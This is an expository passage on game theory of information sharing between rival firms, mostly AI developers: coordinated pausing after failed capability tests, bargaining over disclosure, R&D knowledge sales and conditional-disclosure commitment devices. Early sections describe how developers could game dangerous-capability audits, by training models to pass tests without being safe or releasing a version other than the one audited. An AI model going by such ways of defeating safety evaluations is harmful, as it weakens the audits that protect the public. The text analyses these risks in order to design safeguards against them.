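In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out a plan of this kind for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Developers would test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and releasing it. Other developers would hear of the failure and pause work on similar models, and all of them would stop publishing related research. The developer would then investigate and add safeguards, and work would resume once the models met a safety threshold.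 Alaga and Schuett described four versions:

| Version | Who runs the tests | How rivals learn of a failure | Who enforces the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or outside testers | The developer publishes it | Nobody, apart from public pressure |
| Contract between developers | An outside auditor | The developer tells them | The other developers, through penalties |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor tells them | The auditor |
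| Legal requirement | An auditor | The regulator tells them | The regulator |

They thought the shared auditor came close to the best balance between usefulness and feasibility, and that the law should eventually require pauses.

Firms may avoid testing if a failed test automatically triggers a pause. Suppose A's model has a 20 per cent chance of containing a flaw that would cost A $50 million after release. If a test finds the flaw first, A can fix it quietly for $20 million, so testing cuts A's expected loss from $10 million to $4 million. But if a failed test forces A alone to pause, B overtakes it and the total cost is $60 million. Testing then raises A's expected loss from $10 million to $12 million, so A would choose not to test. If B must pause too, A falls less far behind. With a total cost of $30 million, A's expected loss from testing is $6 million, which is still less than the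 $10 million it expects to lose without testing, so A tests.

A joint pause may therefore preserve the incentive to test, but A still has a reason to hide any flaw it finds, because fixing it quietly costs $10 million less than reporting it. The voluntary version is weak here because A controls both the test and the announcement. Alaga and Schuett expected developers to be reluctant to publish results that could damage their reputations, and warned that they might run tests in a way that kept their models below the danger threshold.

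Developers that share an auditor agree before any test that it may examine all their most advanced models and tell the other developers if one fails. A can then no longer withhold a bad result, and in the example it still gains by allowing the test. But A can still test its model before the audit and train it to pass without making it safe. The audited model may also differ from the one customers use. Alaga and Schuett noted that OpenAI had released a different version of GPT-4 from the one outside testers had examined. They suggested keeping some test questions secret and checking that the audited and released versions match.

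Some firms would be too eager to trigger a pause. A leader could use one to hold back its competitors, and a firm that was behind could use one to catch up. Alaga and Schuett hoped that open testing methods and protection for whistleblowers would deter false alarms, since faking a failure would probably need the cooperation of several teams. But publishing the methods also makes it easier to train a model to pass the tests. Repeated false alarms could also lead people to ignore a real one.

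The most direct safeguard would be for B to inspect A's failed test. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, having labs scrutinise each other was among the least supported proposals, although more respondents agreed with it than disagreed. In the same survey, 93 per cent agreed that labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

Alaga and Schuett also warned that an agreement between competitors to stop work might violate American and European antitrust law, and suggested that each developer could instead make its own commitment to a third party. According to Clark's newsletter *Import AI*, about 1,300 employees, including senior staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, asked the American government in 2026 to help pace AI progress. B has less reason to suspect a trick in such a request than in a warning from A alone, because B's own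 staff signed it and a government-backed slowdown could apply to every lab.

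## Bargaining over the terms of disclosure

Rivals that want to exchange information have to agree on what each will reveal, when, and in return for what. Such talks can fail even when a deal would benefit both firms, because each gains by misstating what the deal is worth to it.

### Why worthwhile deals fail

Suppose firm A has a method that firm B wants. Revealing it would cost A between $0 and $100 million in lost business, and learning it would be worth between $0 and $100 million to B. Each firm knows only its own figure and considers every value of the other's equally likely. If A's cost is $40 million and B's gain is $60 million, any price between those amounts would benefit both firms. But each firm, like the seller in Myerson's example, has a reason to misstate its figure.

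Suppose each firm names a price, and they settle on the midpoint if B's offer is at least as high as A's demand. In one equilibrium, A asks for $25 million plus two thirds of its cost, and B offers $8.3 million plus two thirds of its gain. With the figures above, A asks for $51.7 million, B offers $48.3 million, and the talks fail. The firms reach a deal only when B's gain exceeds A's cost by at least $25 million. That happens 28 per cent of the time, although a deal would be worthwhile 50 per cent of the time.

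Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no other procedure can fully solve this problem. Their theorem covers a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation, and whose possible valuations overlap, so neither can be sure a deal is worthwhile. If both are free to walk away and no outsider puts in money, no bargaining procedure produces a deal exactly when one is worthwhile.

It is difficult to give both firms a financial reason to be honest. B has no reason to understate its gain if it pays A's reported cost, which B cannot influence. A has no reason to overstate its cost if it receives B's reported gain. But if A's cost is $40 million and B's gain is $60 million, B pays $40 million, A receives $60 million, and an outsider has to supply the other $20 million. This shortfall always equals the whole benefit of the deal, so the outsider would have to contribute $16.7 million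 on average.

The theorem does not apply if both firms know from the start that a deal is worthwhile. If A's cost is never above $40 million and B's gain is never below $60 million, a fixed price of $50 million always works, and neither firm has to report anything.

Fearon (1995) asked why states go to war when a settlement would spare both sides the losses. One of his answers was that each side knows its own strength better than its opponent does and has an incentive to misrepresent it. Two firms that could form a joint venture instead of racing for a $100 million prize can face the same problem. Suppose racing costs each firm $10 million, and firm A's chance of winning is either 80 per cent or 50 per cent, which only A knows. A strong A expects $70 million from racing and a weak A expects $40 million, so A would accept no less than that from the joint venture.

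Offering A $70 million leaves B with $30 million for certain. Offering $40 million leaves B with $60 million if A is weak, but if A is strong, it refuses and races, and B expects $10 million. If B thinks the two cases are equally likely, the lower offer gives it $35 million on average, so it makes that offer. If A is strong, the two firms then race and waste $20 million. A cannot prevent this by saying that it is strong, because a weak A would say so too.

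A could show B its evidence, but Fearon pointed out that revealing a military advantage may destroy it. If the evidence let B copy enough to cut A's chance of winning from 80 to 60 per cent, B would need to offer A only $50 million. A would rather stay silent and race. Fearon's other main explanation for war was that a side whose power is growing may be unable to commit to keeping today's terms. Sharing know-how can create this problem, because it strengthens the receiving firm's position the next time the two negotiate.

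### Selling knowledge in the middle of a race

A firm that is ahead in a research race might sell its know-how to the firm behind. *Bargaining and Sharing Innovative Knowledge* (D'Aspremont, Bhattacharya and Gérard-Varet, 2000) describes conditions under which such a sale always goes through, even though the buyer does not know how much the seller knows.

Two firms are trying to make the same invention, and the first to succeed gets a patent. The leader, A, has an invention rate of λ, and the laggard, B, has a rate of µ. Let λ be 3 per decade and µ be 1 per decade, so that A would take three years and four months on average if it worked alone and B would take ten years. Both firms discount future money at a rate δ of 1 per decade, or about 10 per cent a year. If the patent is worth $100 million, then without disclosure

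A expects $100 million × λ/(λ + µ + δ) = $60 million,

B expects $100 million × µ/(λ + µ + δ) = $20 million.

If A discloses everything it knows, B's rate also rises to 3. The average wait for the invention falls from 30 months to 20, which raises the firms' combined expected value from $80 million to $85.7 million. But A is now no more likely to win than B, so it needs compensation. D'Aspremont and colleagues have B pay A a fee out of the patent's value, but only if B wins.

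| Terms | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | $60.0 million | $20.0 million |
| Full disclosure, no fee | $42.9 million | $42.9 million |
| Full disclosure, fee of 40% of the prize | $60.0 million | $25.7 million |
| Full disclosure, fee of 46.7% | $62.9 million | $22.9 million |
| Full disclosure, fee of 53.3% | $65.7 million | $20.0 million |

A will not accept less than 40 per cent, and B will not pay more than 53.3 per cent. B does not know λ, however, and the right fee depends on it. If λ were 6, A would need at least 62.5 per cent. B therefore offers a schedule of fees that rise with the amount A discloses. Let D be the invention rate that B reaches with A's help. One possible schedule is

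fee = (D − µ)/(D + µ + δ).

Under this schedule, a firm whose own rate is D gets exactly its outside option if it discloses everything. The table shows what A, whose rate is 3, would get by disclosing different amounts.

| B's rate after disclosure | Fee if B wins | A expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (A discloses nothing) | 0% | $60.0 million |
| 1.5 | 14.3% | $58.4 million |
| 2 | 25% | $58.3 million |
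| 2.5 | 33.3% | $59.0 million |
| 3 (A discloses everything) | 40% | $60.0 million |

Under this schedule, partial disclosure is the worst choice. A fee of 25 per cent covers the loss of a leader whose own rate is only 2, but A is faster than that and was more likely to win, so it loses more when B speeds up. D'Aspremont and colleagues prove that partial disclosure is never the leader's best choice under the schedules they study, which give the leader a fixed share of the gain from full disclosure. Under these schedules, full disclosure is always at least as good for the leader as disclosing nothing.

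The division of the gain depends on who makes the offers. If B does, it can offer the schedule above and keep the whole $5.7 million gain, except for a token amount to ensure that A accepts. This is unusual, because an informed party can normally keep some of the gain by pretending to be a different type. For example, when A's cost of disclosing was private, A could ask for more by pretending that the cost was high. Here A cannot pretend to know more than it does, because it would have to disclose the extra knowledge, and it loses by pretending to know less.

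Waiting does not help A either. B's schedule already suits every type of leader, so B has no reason to improve its offer. This differs from a better-known bargaining problem, in which a seller makes repeated offers to a buyer whose valuation it doesn't know. If that seller can change its offer quickly, the buyer waits for a lower price, and the seller ends up charging little more than the least eager buyer would pay.

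If A makes the offers, it can keep the whole gain instead, but only by proposing full disclosure for 53.3 per cent as a single package. If it let B choose from a schedule that took the whole gain at every level of knowledge, B would buy only enough to reach a rate of about 1.8, pay about 33 per cent, and expect $20.9 million instead of $20 million. If the firms take turns making offers and can reply quickly, B again gets nearly the whole gain. An equal split of the $85.7 million would give A $42.9 million, which is less than the $60 million it can get by walking away, so its threat to walk away secures that $60 million but no more.

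These results depend on what B and the courts can check. Suppose A's rate is really 2, but it claims that its knowledge would bring B's rate to 3. A collects a fee of 40 per cent instead of 25 per cent and expects $56 million instead of $50 million. B expects $24 million from the deal, less than the $25 million it would expect without one. D'Aspremont and colleagues assume that B would detect the false claim, for instance by trying A's testing technique on synthetic samples. They also assume that after the invention a court can establish who made it first and how much A had disclosed, so B cannot deny what it received. Bhattacharya and Ritter, by contrast, assumed that courts could never measure disclosed knowledge, so the firm in their model discloses to impress investors and does not sell licences.

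The model is also consistent with the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, because only A has private information (everyone knows B's rate) and full disclosure always raises the combined value when A is ahead. If B also had secret research under way, A could not tell how much its knowledge was worth to B, and B would have a reason to understate that value.

How B pays also matters. If B paid up front, the result would be guaranteed to hold only when A's rate was below µ + δ, which is 2 in this example. If A were faster, it might sell only part of its knowledge. With several possible buyers, A might also struggle to promise one of them exclusive access, because a court can't check what A disclosed until a buyer has made the invention.

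A seller's preferred form of payment can reveal what it knows. Suppose A's method is worth either $40 million or $10 million to B, and only A knows which. If B offers a choice between $9 million up front and 80 per cent of the benefit later, A takes the share when the method is worth $40 million, because it expects $32 million, and the cash when it is worth $10 million, because the share would bring only $8 million. *Cooperation in R&D* (Bhattacharya, d'Aspremont and colleagues, 2012) reviews such models, including one by Gallini and Wright in which innovators offer low-value innovations for an up-front fee and high-value ones for a royalty. The arrangement eases Arrow's information paradox because B does not have to judge the method before agreeing to buy it. However, the firms must be able to measure the benefit afterwards.

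### Equal terms without money

Rivals that are wary of paying each other may instead agree to tell each other everything they know. In the race above, A would then expect $42.9 million instead of $60 million, so it would refuse such an agreement, even though the exchange would raise the firms' combined value.

A would refuse equal terms even if B had valuable knowledge of its own. Suppose pooling raises both firms to a common rate r. Each then expects $100 million × r/(2r + δ), which is less than $50 million however high r is. A leader that expects $60 million without pooling therefore cannot gain from any exchange that makes the two firms equal.

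Equal terms can work for firms that start with similar rates and know different things. If both have a rate of 1, each expects $33.3 million, which rises to $40 million if pooling raises both rates to 2. The starting rates do not have to be equal, but the gap between them may have to be small. If A's rate is 3 and pooling would bring both firms to 4, A agrees only if B's rate is already at least 2.75.

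A leader that is further ahead needs unequal terms. A could give B narrower access, or the same access later. Either would reduce what B must give in return, but B must still give something, because anything that speeds B up costs A money. In this example, B gains $4 for every $3 that A loses by disclosing, however much A discloses and whenever it does so.

Suppose B cannot pay cash but can give A the test score of its own product. In the example of the $40 million protection, knowing a rival's score was worth $8 million. Full disclosure would cost A $17.1 million, so A would not trade all its know-how for the score. But if A disclosed only enough to raise B's rate from 1 to 1.7, A would lose $7.4 million and B would gain $9.8 million. A could instead promise to disclose everything after 19 months if neither firm had made the invention by then, which would cost A $7.8 million and bring B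 $10.4 million. Either trade would benefit both firms if handing over the score cost B little, but the second requires a way to hold A to its promise.

B could also pay in shares. If B's only asset is its chance of winning the patent, a 40 per cent stake in B is worth as much to A as the 40 per cent fee. Or B could supply equipment or staff that make A faster. To compensate A for full disclosure, these would have to double A's rate from 3 to 6. A would then again expect $60 million, and B would expect $30 million.

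Equal terms in joint testing may benefit one firm more than the other. Suppose firm A is ahead of firm B, and each firm's testers spend a month with the other's product. B's testers see more advanced work than their own firm's, while A's testers may see little that is new. A might agree to joint testing if it could limit B's testers to measuring its product's score, though B might still have to give A's testers fuller access.

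### Trading one idea at a time

A leader can also disclose what it knows in exchange for a rival's future ideas. The minimill engineers whom von Hippel interviewed traded know-how this way. But a rival could take the help and give nothing back, or reply with false information.

Ganglmair, Holcomb and Myung (2019), in *Expectations of Reciprocity when Competitors Share Information*, tested Stein's (2008) model of why competitors can keep sharing information honestly. In the model, two firms take turns having ideas, and each idea builds on the one before. If one firm keeps an idea to itself, the other cannot come up with the next one, and the exchange ends.

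Suppose A and B can each sell to 400 customers who would pay up to $1 for a product that costs $1 to make. Each new idea cuts the remaining cost by a quarter. The firms compete on price for 150 of each firm's customers, who can buy from either. If A has the first idea and keeps it to itself, its cost falls to 75 cents and it earns $100. If A tells B, price competition eliminates A's profit on the 150 shared customers, so A earns $62.50 if there are no further ideas. But B may have the next idea and pass it back. If each firm has a 90 per cent chance of improving on the other's last idea, and both always share, A expects to earn $192. If the chance is 50 per cent, A expects to earn $100, the same as it would by staying silent.

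The general condition for sharing is

p × β ≥ θ,

where p is the chance of a further idea, β is the value of each idea relative to the one before, and θ is the proportion of customers the firms compete for. In the example, β is 0.75 and θ is 0.375, so p must be at least 0.5. The condition is the same in every round, because the benefit of continuing and the advantage from stopping shrink at the same rate.

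Firms A and B exchange ideas honestly only because each needs the other's ideas to make progress. If B could come up with its next idea without hearing A's, A would do best to send B a false one, since B would find out only after the conversation was over. When B needs A's idea, a false one leaves B with nothing to send back.

Passing the ideas on to a third firm, C, is less attractive. When A and B talk, each risks one idea to get one back, but if B approaches C, it has to give away everything it has learned. Suppose firms compete with each neighbour for 10 per cent of their customers, each idea cuts the remaining cost by 5 per cent, and the chance of a further idea is 50 per cent. B then talks to C only if it has six ideas or fewer. Minor know-how can therefore spread through a whole industry while the most valuable stays with a few firms. The minimill engineers von Hippel studied likewise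 kept back anything vital to their own firm.

Ganglmair and colleagues had 100 students play the game with the numbers in the example. They presented it as two fund managers swapping investment ideas. They varied each player's chance of having a new idea. Player A always had the first idea and had to decide whether to share it.

| A's chance of a new idea | B's chance of a new idea | How often A shared the first idea | A's average estimate of the chance that B would share | Average number of rounds |
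|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 89% | 77% | 5.6 |
| 50% | 90% | 81% | 62% | 2.6 |
| 90% | 50% | 63% | 49% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 50% | 59% | 56% | 1.4 |

Players shared more when the other player was more likely to have an idea to give back, and when they expected the other player to be willing to share it. Player A was 3.4 to 6.1 per cent more likely to share for each 10-percentage-point increase in B's chance of having an idea, and 5.6 to 6.3 per cent more likely for each 10-point increase in A's own estimate that B would share. Ganglmair and colleagues conclude that doubts about a rival's intentions hold back exchange more than doubts about its ability. Players who had been through failed exchanges were also less inclined to share.

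The evidence on ability is stronger than the evidence on intentions. The experimenters set each player's chance of having an idea, but the players formed their own expectations about whether others would share, and people inclined to share may assume that others are too. Many players were also more generous than the model predicts. When both had a 50 per cent chance, A could not gain by sharing even if it was certain that B would do the same, yet players shared 59 per cent of first ideas.

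### As the project nears completion

In Stein's model, the firms have the same reason to share in every round. But most research projects are worth nothing until they are finished, and a firm near the end may have more to lose by helping a rival. *Optimal Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of Research and Development* (Erkal and Minehart, 2007) models two firms that must each complete the same series of equally difficult steps before they can sell anything. Each can see how far the other has got. Whenever one is ahead, it can share its results for a fee, and it does so if sharing raises the firms' combined profits.

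Suppose there are two steps, and each takes a year on average. Research costs each firm $1 million a year, and the firms discount future profits at 10 per cent a year. A firm alone in the market earns $10 million a year. Once both firms have finished, each earns $4 million a year.

If A has finished both steps and B has one left, sharing saves B $1 million a year in research costs, but it also cuts the firms' combined sales profits from $10 million a year to $8 million for as long as B would have taken to finish on its own. The firms together expect $80.0 million if they share and $80.9 million if they don't, so no fee can make both better off. If A has finished only the first step and B has finished none, they expect $76.1 million if they share and $74.2 million if they don't. B saves the same amount of work as in the first case, but A gives up less because it was not certain to finish first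 and may still do so after sharing.

Erkal and Minehart prove that, whenever the firm behind would carry on without help, firms that share late in a project also share earlier when they are the same distance apart. Firms that share early may still stop sharing later, even if the distance between them is unchanged.

The pattern can reverse if the trailing firm might give up. Suppose research costs each firm $10 million a year, and two competing firms would earn only $1.5 million a year each. If A finishes the first step and keeps it secret, B quits, because continuing would cost more than B could expect to earn. A alone then expects $81.8 million, whereas the two firms together would expect only $19.0 million if A shared. But if A had finished and B had one step left, B would continue whether or not A shared. Sharing would then raise their combined value from $27.3 million to $30.0 million.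 A leader may therefore refuse to share early, when secrecy can make its rival quit, but agree to share later, when the rival would continue anyway.

If firms could also fix prices together, they would share at every stage, because they would avoid repeating each other's work and lose nothing to competition. A competition authority therefore has reason to be wary when rivals suddenly become willing to share near the end of a project.

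These results assume that each firm can see the other's progress. *Information Sharing in Joint Research and Development* (Chuma, Fujimura and colleagues, 2007) examines how this visibility affects firms that have already agreed to work together. In one of its models, two partners invest in two stages, and before they decide on the second, an evaluator may tell each what the other contributed in the first.

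Suppose two firms do complementary work in two stages. Each earns $1 million per unit of its own work, plus $250,000 times the product of the two firms' total units. A firm that does x units in a stage pays x²/2 million dollars. If neither sees the other's first-stage work, each does 2 units in both stages and nets $4.0 million. If an evaluator accurately reports the first-stage work to both firms, each does about 2.5 units in the first stage and 2.2 in the second, and nets $4.6 million. Each firm does more in the first stage because its partner will see the work and respond by doing more in the second.

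The evaluator has to be competent and trusted by both sides. When the firms' work is complementary, each wants its partner to think it has contributed a lot, and would exaggerate if nobody checked. The effect on effort can also reverse if one firm's work makes its partner's less necessary, because each would then hold back in the first stage so that the other would do more in the second.

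## Agreements to disclose only if the rival does

Two firms that would both gain from exchanging information may fail to do so because neither wants to go first. Suppose A and B have each tested their own product. Learning the other's score would be worth $8 million to each firm, and revealing its own would cost it $3 million. If A reveals its score first, B already has what it wanted and would lose $3 million by revealing its own. A expects this and reveals nothing, so each firm misses a net gain of $5 million.

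A binding promise to disclose only if the rival does would solve this problem. It can also help with the harder problem that arises when an inspection reveals more than the fact in dispute.

### A strong country with a weak point

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates the harder problem with a model of war adapted from Slantchev and Tarar's *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*. Country 1 proposes a division of a disputed territory, and if Country 2 rejects it, they fight. Suppose the territory is worth 100 points and each side loses 10 points by going to war. Country 2 wins 80 per cent of the time if its army is strong and 50 per cent if it is weak. Only Country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak, and Country 1 considers both equally likely.

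A strong Country 2 expects 70 points from war and a weak one expects 40. As in the joint-venture example in the last section, the uninformed side does best to offer 40, which a strong opponent refuses. In general, Country 1 makes the low offer when it puts the chance of a strong army below

(pS − pW) / (pS − pW + c₁ + c₂),

where pS and pW are a strong and a weak Country 2's chances of winning, and c₁ and c₂ are the two sides' costs of war as fractions of the territory's value. Here the threshold is 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent.

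If inspectors could measure the army and nothing else, a strong country would lose nothing by admitting them, and unraveling would expose the weak ones. But in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and Country 1 can attack either place by surprise, whether or not there is a war. Suppose that Country 1 gains 5 points and Country 2 loses 20 if Country 1 attacks the right place, but Country 1 loses 10 if it attacks the wrong one. Country 1 won't attack on a guess, because it would lose 2.5 points on average. But inspectors would see the weak point as well as the army. Country 1 would then offer 70 points and attack the weak point anyway, leaving Country 2 with 50. A strong Country 2 therefore refuses the inspection and fights.

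Firms can face the same problem. In the joint-venture example, where the alternative was a race for a $100 million prize, suppose B's testers could establish whether A is strong but would also see which of two methods A uses. Copying the right method would gain B $5 million and cost A $20 million, while trying to copy the wrong one would waste $10 million of B's money. If A is strong, the outcomes are:

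| What A does | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the test and races | $70 million | $10 million |
| Allows the test unconditionally | $50 million | $35 million |
| Allows the test only after B has committed itself to fair terms | $75 million | $25 million |

In the last row, B has promised not to copy the method and to give A $75 million if the test shows the method is strong, or $45 million if it shows the method is weak. In each case, A gets $5 million more than it would expect from racing. B keeps $40 million on average, rather than the $35 million it would keep on average by making its low offer without a test.

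### How the commitments work

DiGiovanni and Clifton call a commitment of this kind a device. Each firm learns its own information and then submits a device, at the same time as its rival. The exchange between A and B then runs as follows:

1. A's device reads B's device, and B's reads A's.
2. If each finds the device that the agreement calls for, both disclose their firm's information.
3. Both firms carry out the agreed plan, which can depend on everything they have disclosed.
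4. If B has submitted any other device, A's device discloses nothing and takes whatever action holds B's payoff down the most.

With three or more firms, those that submitted the right device still disclose to each other so that they can coordinate the punishment, but they disclose nothing to the firm that did not submit it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that these devices can sustain an outcome in equilibrium exactly when it is feasible and interim individually rational. An outcome is feasible if some joint plan, possibly including a lottery, would produce it. It is interim individually rational if every firm, whatever it privately knows, does at least as well as it could if the others punished it. This requirement is weaker than beating the outside option, because punishment may leave a firm worse off than if the talks had failed.

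The proof is to check whether either firm could gain by submitting a different device. In the joint-venture example, suppose A's device responds to any device other than the agreed one by racing, whatever B offers. If B submits a different device, it expects $10 million if A is strong and $40 million if A is weak, or $25 million on average, which is less than the $40 million it gets under the agreement. If A submits a different device instead, B's device offers it nothing. A then races and gets $70 million or $40 million, less than the $75 million or $45 million it would get under the agreement.

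The punishment has to work even when the punisher does not know its target's type, since the target may have disclosed nothing. The punisher must also keep its own information secret. A's device must therefore check B's device before opening the product, because otherwise B could submit a device that copies the method. Submitting the device reveals nothing, because A submits the same one whether A is strong or weak.

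The converse of the theorem also holds. No equilibrium can give a firm less than this minimum, because the firm could instead submit a device that ignores its rival's device and takes the best available action.

### Why the firms need not report honestly

If A is weak, it would like B to think it is strong, because it would then receive $75 million instead of $45 million. An agreement that relied on A's own report would therefore not be incentive compatible. These devices remove the opportunity to lie by basing A's share on the test result and giving A no share unless it allows the test.

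Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, had already analysed parties that can make conditional commitments but cannot prove what they know. The outcomes they can sustain must be incentive compatible as well as feasible and interim individually rational. For A and B, an agreement that always avoided the race would then have to pay A the same amount whether it was strong or weak, and that amount would have to be at least $70 million. B would get at most $30 million, less than the $35 million it expects without an agreement. Verifiable disclosure also removes the obstacle in the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem if each firm can prove what a deal is worth to it.

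Peters and Szentes (2012), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, study contracts whose terms depend on the text of other contracts. When nobody has private information, they too find that players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than punishment would. With private information, players can sustain fewer outcomes than a central planner could arrange. One reason is that a player's choice of contract may depend on what it knows, so the choice reveals information that a rival's contract can respond to. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that players disclose unconditionally under these contracts, so a player that has to punish a rival has already revealed its information.

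Conditional disclosure can also increase profits in a contest. In the example from Kovenock and colleagues, where winning was worth between $0 and $100 million to each firm, the firms averaged $16.7 million each whether both shared their values or neither did. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), an earlier version of their paper, considers a different agreement, in which both firms prove their values, the one with the lower value stays out, and the other wins with a token effort. This doubles each firm's average profit to about $33.3 million. A competition authority would probably treat the agreement as collusion, and if the effort would have gone into useful research, the public loses that research. The theorem covers only the payoffs of the firms in the agreement.

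### Promises that refer to each other

If two firms each promise to disclose if the other does, they keep their promises whether both disclose or neither does, so the promises do not determine which happens. Some other pairs of promises cannot both be kept. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes two retailers that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements.

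Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem by making each commitment depend on the other commitment rather than on the resulting action. Each advertisement must name a definite price for every advertisement the competitor might place. Similarly, A's device checks only whether B has submitted a particular device, a question that always has a yes-or-no answer.

Peters and Szentes find a real example in American tax law. Pennsylvania exempts people who work there but live in another state if that state has a reciprocal agreement. This definition refers to itself, because a reciprocal agreement is one that exempts the residents of states with reciprocal agreements. Peters and Szentes show that parties can write such contracts unambiguously by giving every possible text a code number and making each contract depend on the other's number.

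Exact matching is fragile, however, because A's device will punish B even if B's lawyers write a commitment with the same effect in different words. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct a version in which each firm submits a computer program that checks how the other program behaves.

These agreements build on a program that Oesterheld designed in 2019. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. When two copies meet, each simulates the other simulating it, until a program at some level cooperates unconditionally. Each program above that level copies the one it simulates, so the original programs cooperate too.

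When firms have private information, a firm cannot carry out the agreed plan until it knows what its rival knows. Each program must therefore determine both whether to disclose and how to act, and the chain of simulations ends only when the programs stop checking at two successive levels. All the programs use the same random signal, so they stop together. They cannot detect how deep in the chain they are, because a program that could detect it was inside a simulation could cooperate there and cheat in the real exchange.

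The price of this flexibility is that a cheat can sometimes gain a little. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that the gain is at most

(the highest payoff any firm could get) × ((1 − ε)⁻² − 1).

If the highest payoff is $100 million and ε is 1 per cent, the limit is about $2 million. A smaller ε reduces the limit but lengthens the chain. The programs go through an average of about 10,000 levels before they stop if ε is 1 per cent, and about a million if it is 0.1 per cent. The construction proves that firms can escape the circularity, but it is far from practical.

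Letting a rival read the program is also risky because the code may contain the information the firm wants to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private data in separate modules. Alternatively, AI agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box to read each other's code and report only what the devices allowed. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else.

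### What a contract between two firms can supply

DiGiovanni and Clifton call their framework an idealised standard and acknowledge that no current institution or AI system has both the transparency and the ability to make binding commitments that it requires. An ordinary contract can still provide part of what the framework requires.

It can give B the right to rerun A's test, though that would not reveal A's launch plans or unreported test runs.

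A contract is also a binding commitment that both sides can read. Kalai and colleagues note that legal contracts are already conditional, since each party commits itself only if the other does. This solves the problem of who goes first. If A and B sign an agreement to exchange scores, with a $4 million penalty for withholding one, B would rather disclose and lose $3 million than pay the penalty, so A can safely send its report first.

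The promise not to copy A's method is harder to enforce, because a court can easily tell whether B delivered a report but not where B's engineers got an idea. Suppose the penalty for copying is $30 million and A has a 10 per cent chance of proving that B copied. B would expect to pay $3 million and gain $5 million, so it would copy. A strong A would be left with $58 million on average, including any penalty it collected, so it would refuse the test and race for $70 million instead. With that penalty, the promise deters B only if the chance of proof is above one in six.

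Punishing a firm that refuses to sign is also difficult, because the contract does not bind it. Suppose A proposes to take $80 million if it is strong and $60 million if it is weak. B would keep $30 million on average, less than the $35 million it expects without a deal. The theorem allows this agreement because A could use its device to threaten to race whatever B offered, which would leave B with only $25 million. Without the device, B has no reason to believe the threat, because if B refused to sign and offered a weak A $41 million, A would gain $1 million by accepting instead of racing.

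*Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* (Celik and Peters, 2014) studies contracts without such threats. If the firms' proposals don't match, the contract is void and each firm does whatever is then best for it. The original terms of $75 million and $45 million still work, because they leave both firms better off than failed talks would.

Celik and Peters also find that a firm's proposals can change what its rival expects to earn if the talks fail. In their example, two firms choose output and the price is 80 minus their total output. A's unit cost is 48 or 56 and B's is 52 or 80. If each cost is equally likely and the talks fail, a low-cost A earns 196 when B's cost is still secret. If B's proposals have revealed its cost, A earns 256 when that cost is high and about 128 when it is low, for an average of 192. The average is below 196 because A produces less when it knows B's cost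 is low, and B then produces more. By revealing its cost during the talks, B therefore lowers A's outside option slightly, and A will accept slightly worse terms.

Finally, the firms have to agree on what the test measures and how it affects each side's chances. They then have to negotiate which of the many workable agreements to write into a contract. If A's device requires $75 million for a strong A and B's requires $72 million, the devices do not match and the firms race, although both would have preferred either figure to racing.

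In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler procedure for AI agents. Each agent proposes its own next action, sees what the others propose, and accepts or rejects the whole set. If all accept, each must take the action it proposed. Otherwise, everyone acts freely. The agents do not have to reveal their strategies or source code, which Zhu and colleagues consider impractical, and they face no special punishment if a proposal fails.

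Zhu and colleagues tested this on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players gain if both cooperate, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. The trained agents learned to propose and accept cooperation, and to reject a deal if the other side proposed to defect. But it is also an equilibrium for both agents to always defect. To steer agents away from such outcomes, the researchers added an optional training penalty for proposals that would leave any agent worse off than with no deal. Commercial rivals would have to adopt such a rule voluntarily. All the agents saw the same state of the game, so the experiments did not test bargaining over private information.

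### Exchanging a little at a time

Another of Zhu and colleagues' games resembles an exchange of secrets. In each round, one player can give up 1 point so that the other gains 2, so no deal covering a single round benefits both. When the agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, and both gained.

Firms without an enforceable contract can take turns too, if they expect to need each other again. Suppose A and B exchange new test scores every month, each gaining $8 million and losing $3 million as before, and that after each exchange there is a probability p of another. A firm that withholds its score saves $3 million but loses future exchanges worth 5p/(1 − p) million dollars to it, so sharing is worthwhile if p is at least 3/8. However, *Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* shows that, in a class of games where each player's private information is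 unrelated to the others', players who can commit themselves can achieve every payoff that endless repetition allows, and some that it does not.

If both firms know which exchange is the last, neither has a reason to disclose in it, and so neither has a reason to disclose in any earlier one. Dividing the reports into small parts can help. Suppose firms A and B each have a report covering ten tests, and each result costs $300,000 to reveal and is worth $800,000 to the rival. If they take turns revealing one result at a time, starting with A, then A never risks more than $300,000 before it sees a reply. B will send even its last result if breaking off would cost it more than $300,000 in goodwill. If the firms exchanged whole reports, that loss would have to exceed $3 million.

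This works only for information that firms can share in parts. If B's testers would recognise A's method on their first day, A has to get B's promise before they arrive.

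## Using a mediator

If A doesn't want B's testers to see its method, it can let someone else run the test. A mediator is a third party that receives information from the firms and decides what to pass on, so it can tell B the score and leave out the method. It can also recommend what each firm should do, or keep its message vague, which can be useful because a firm may admit something to a mediator that it wouldn't admit to a rival.

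### How vagueness can make a firm honest

Suppose firm B can use a component made by firm A, build its own, or pay for both as a precaution. A's component is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and only A knows which. The table shows what each firm earns, in millions of dollars.

| A's component | B relies on it | B uses both | B builds its own |
|---|---|---|---|
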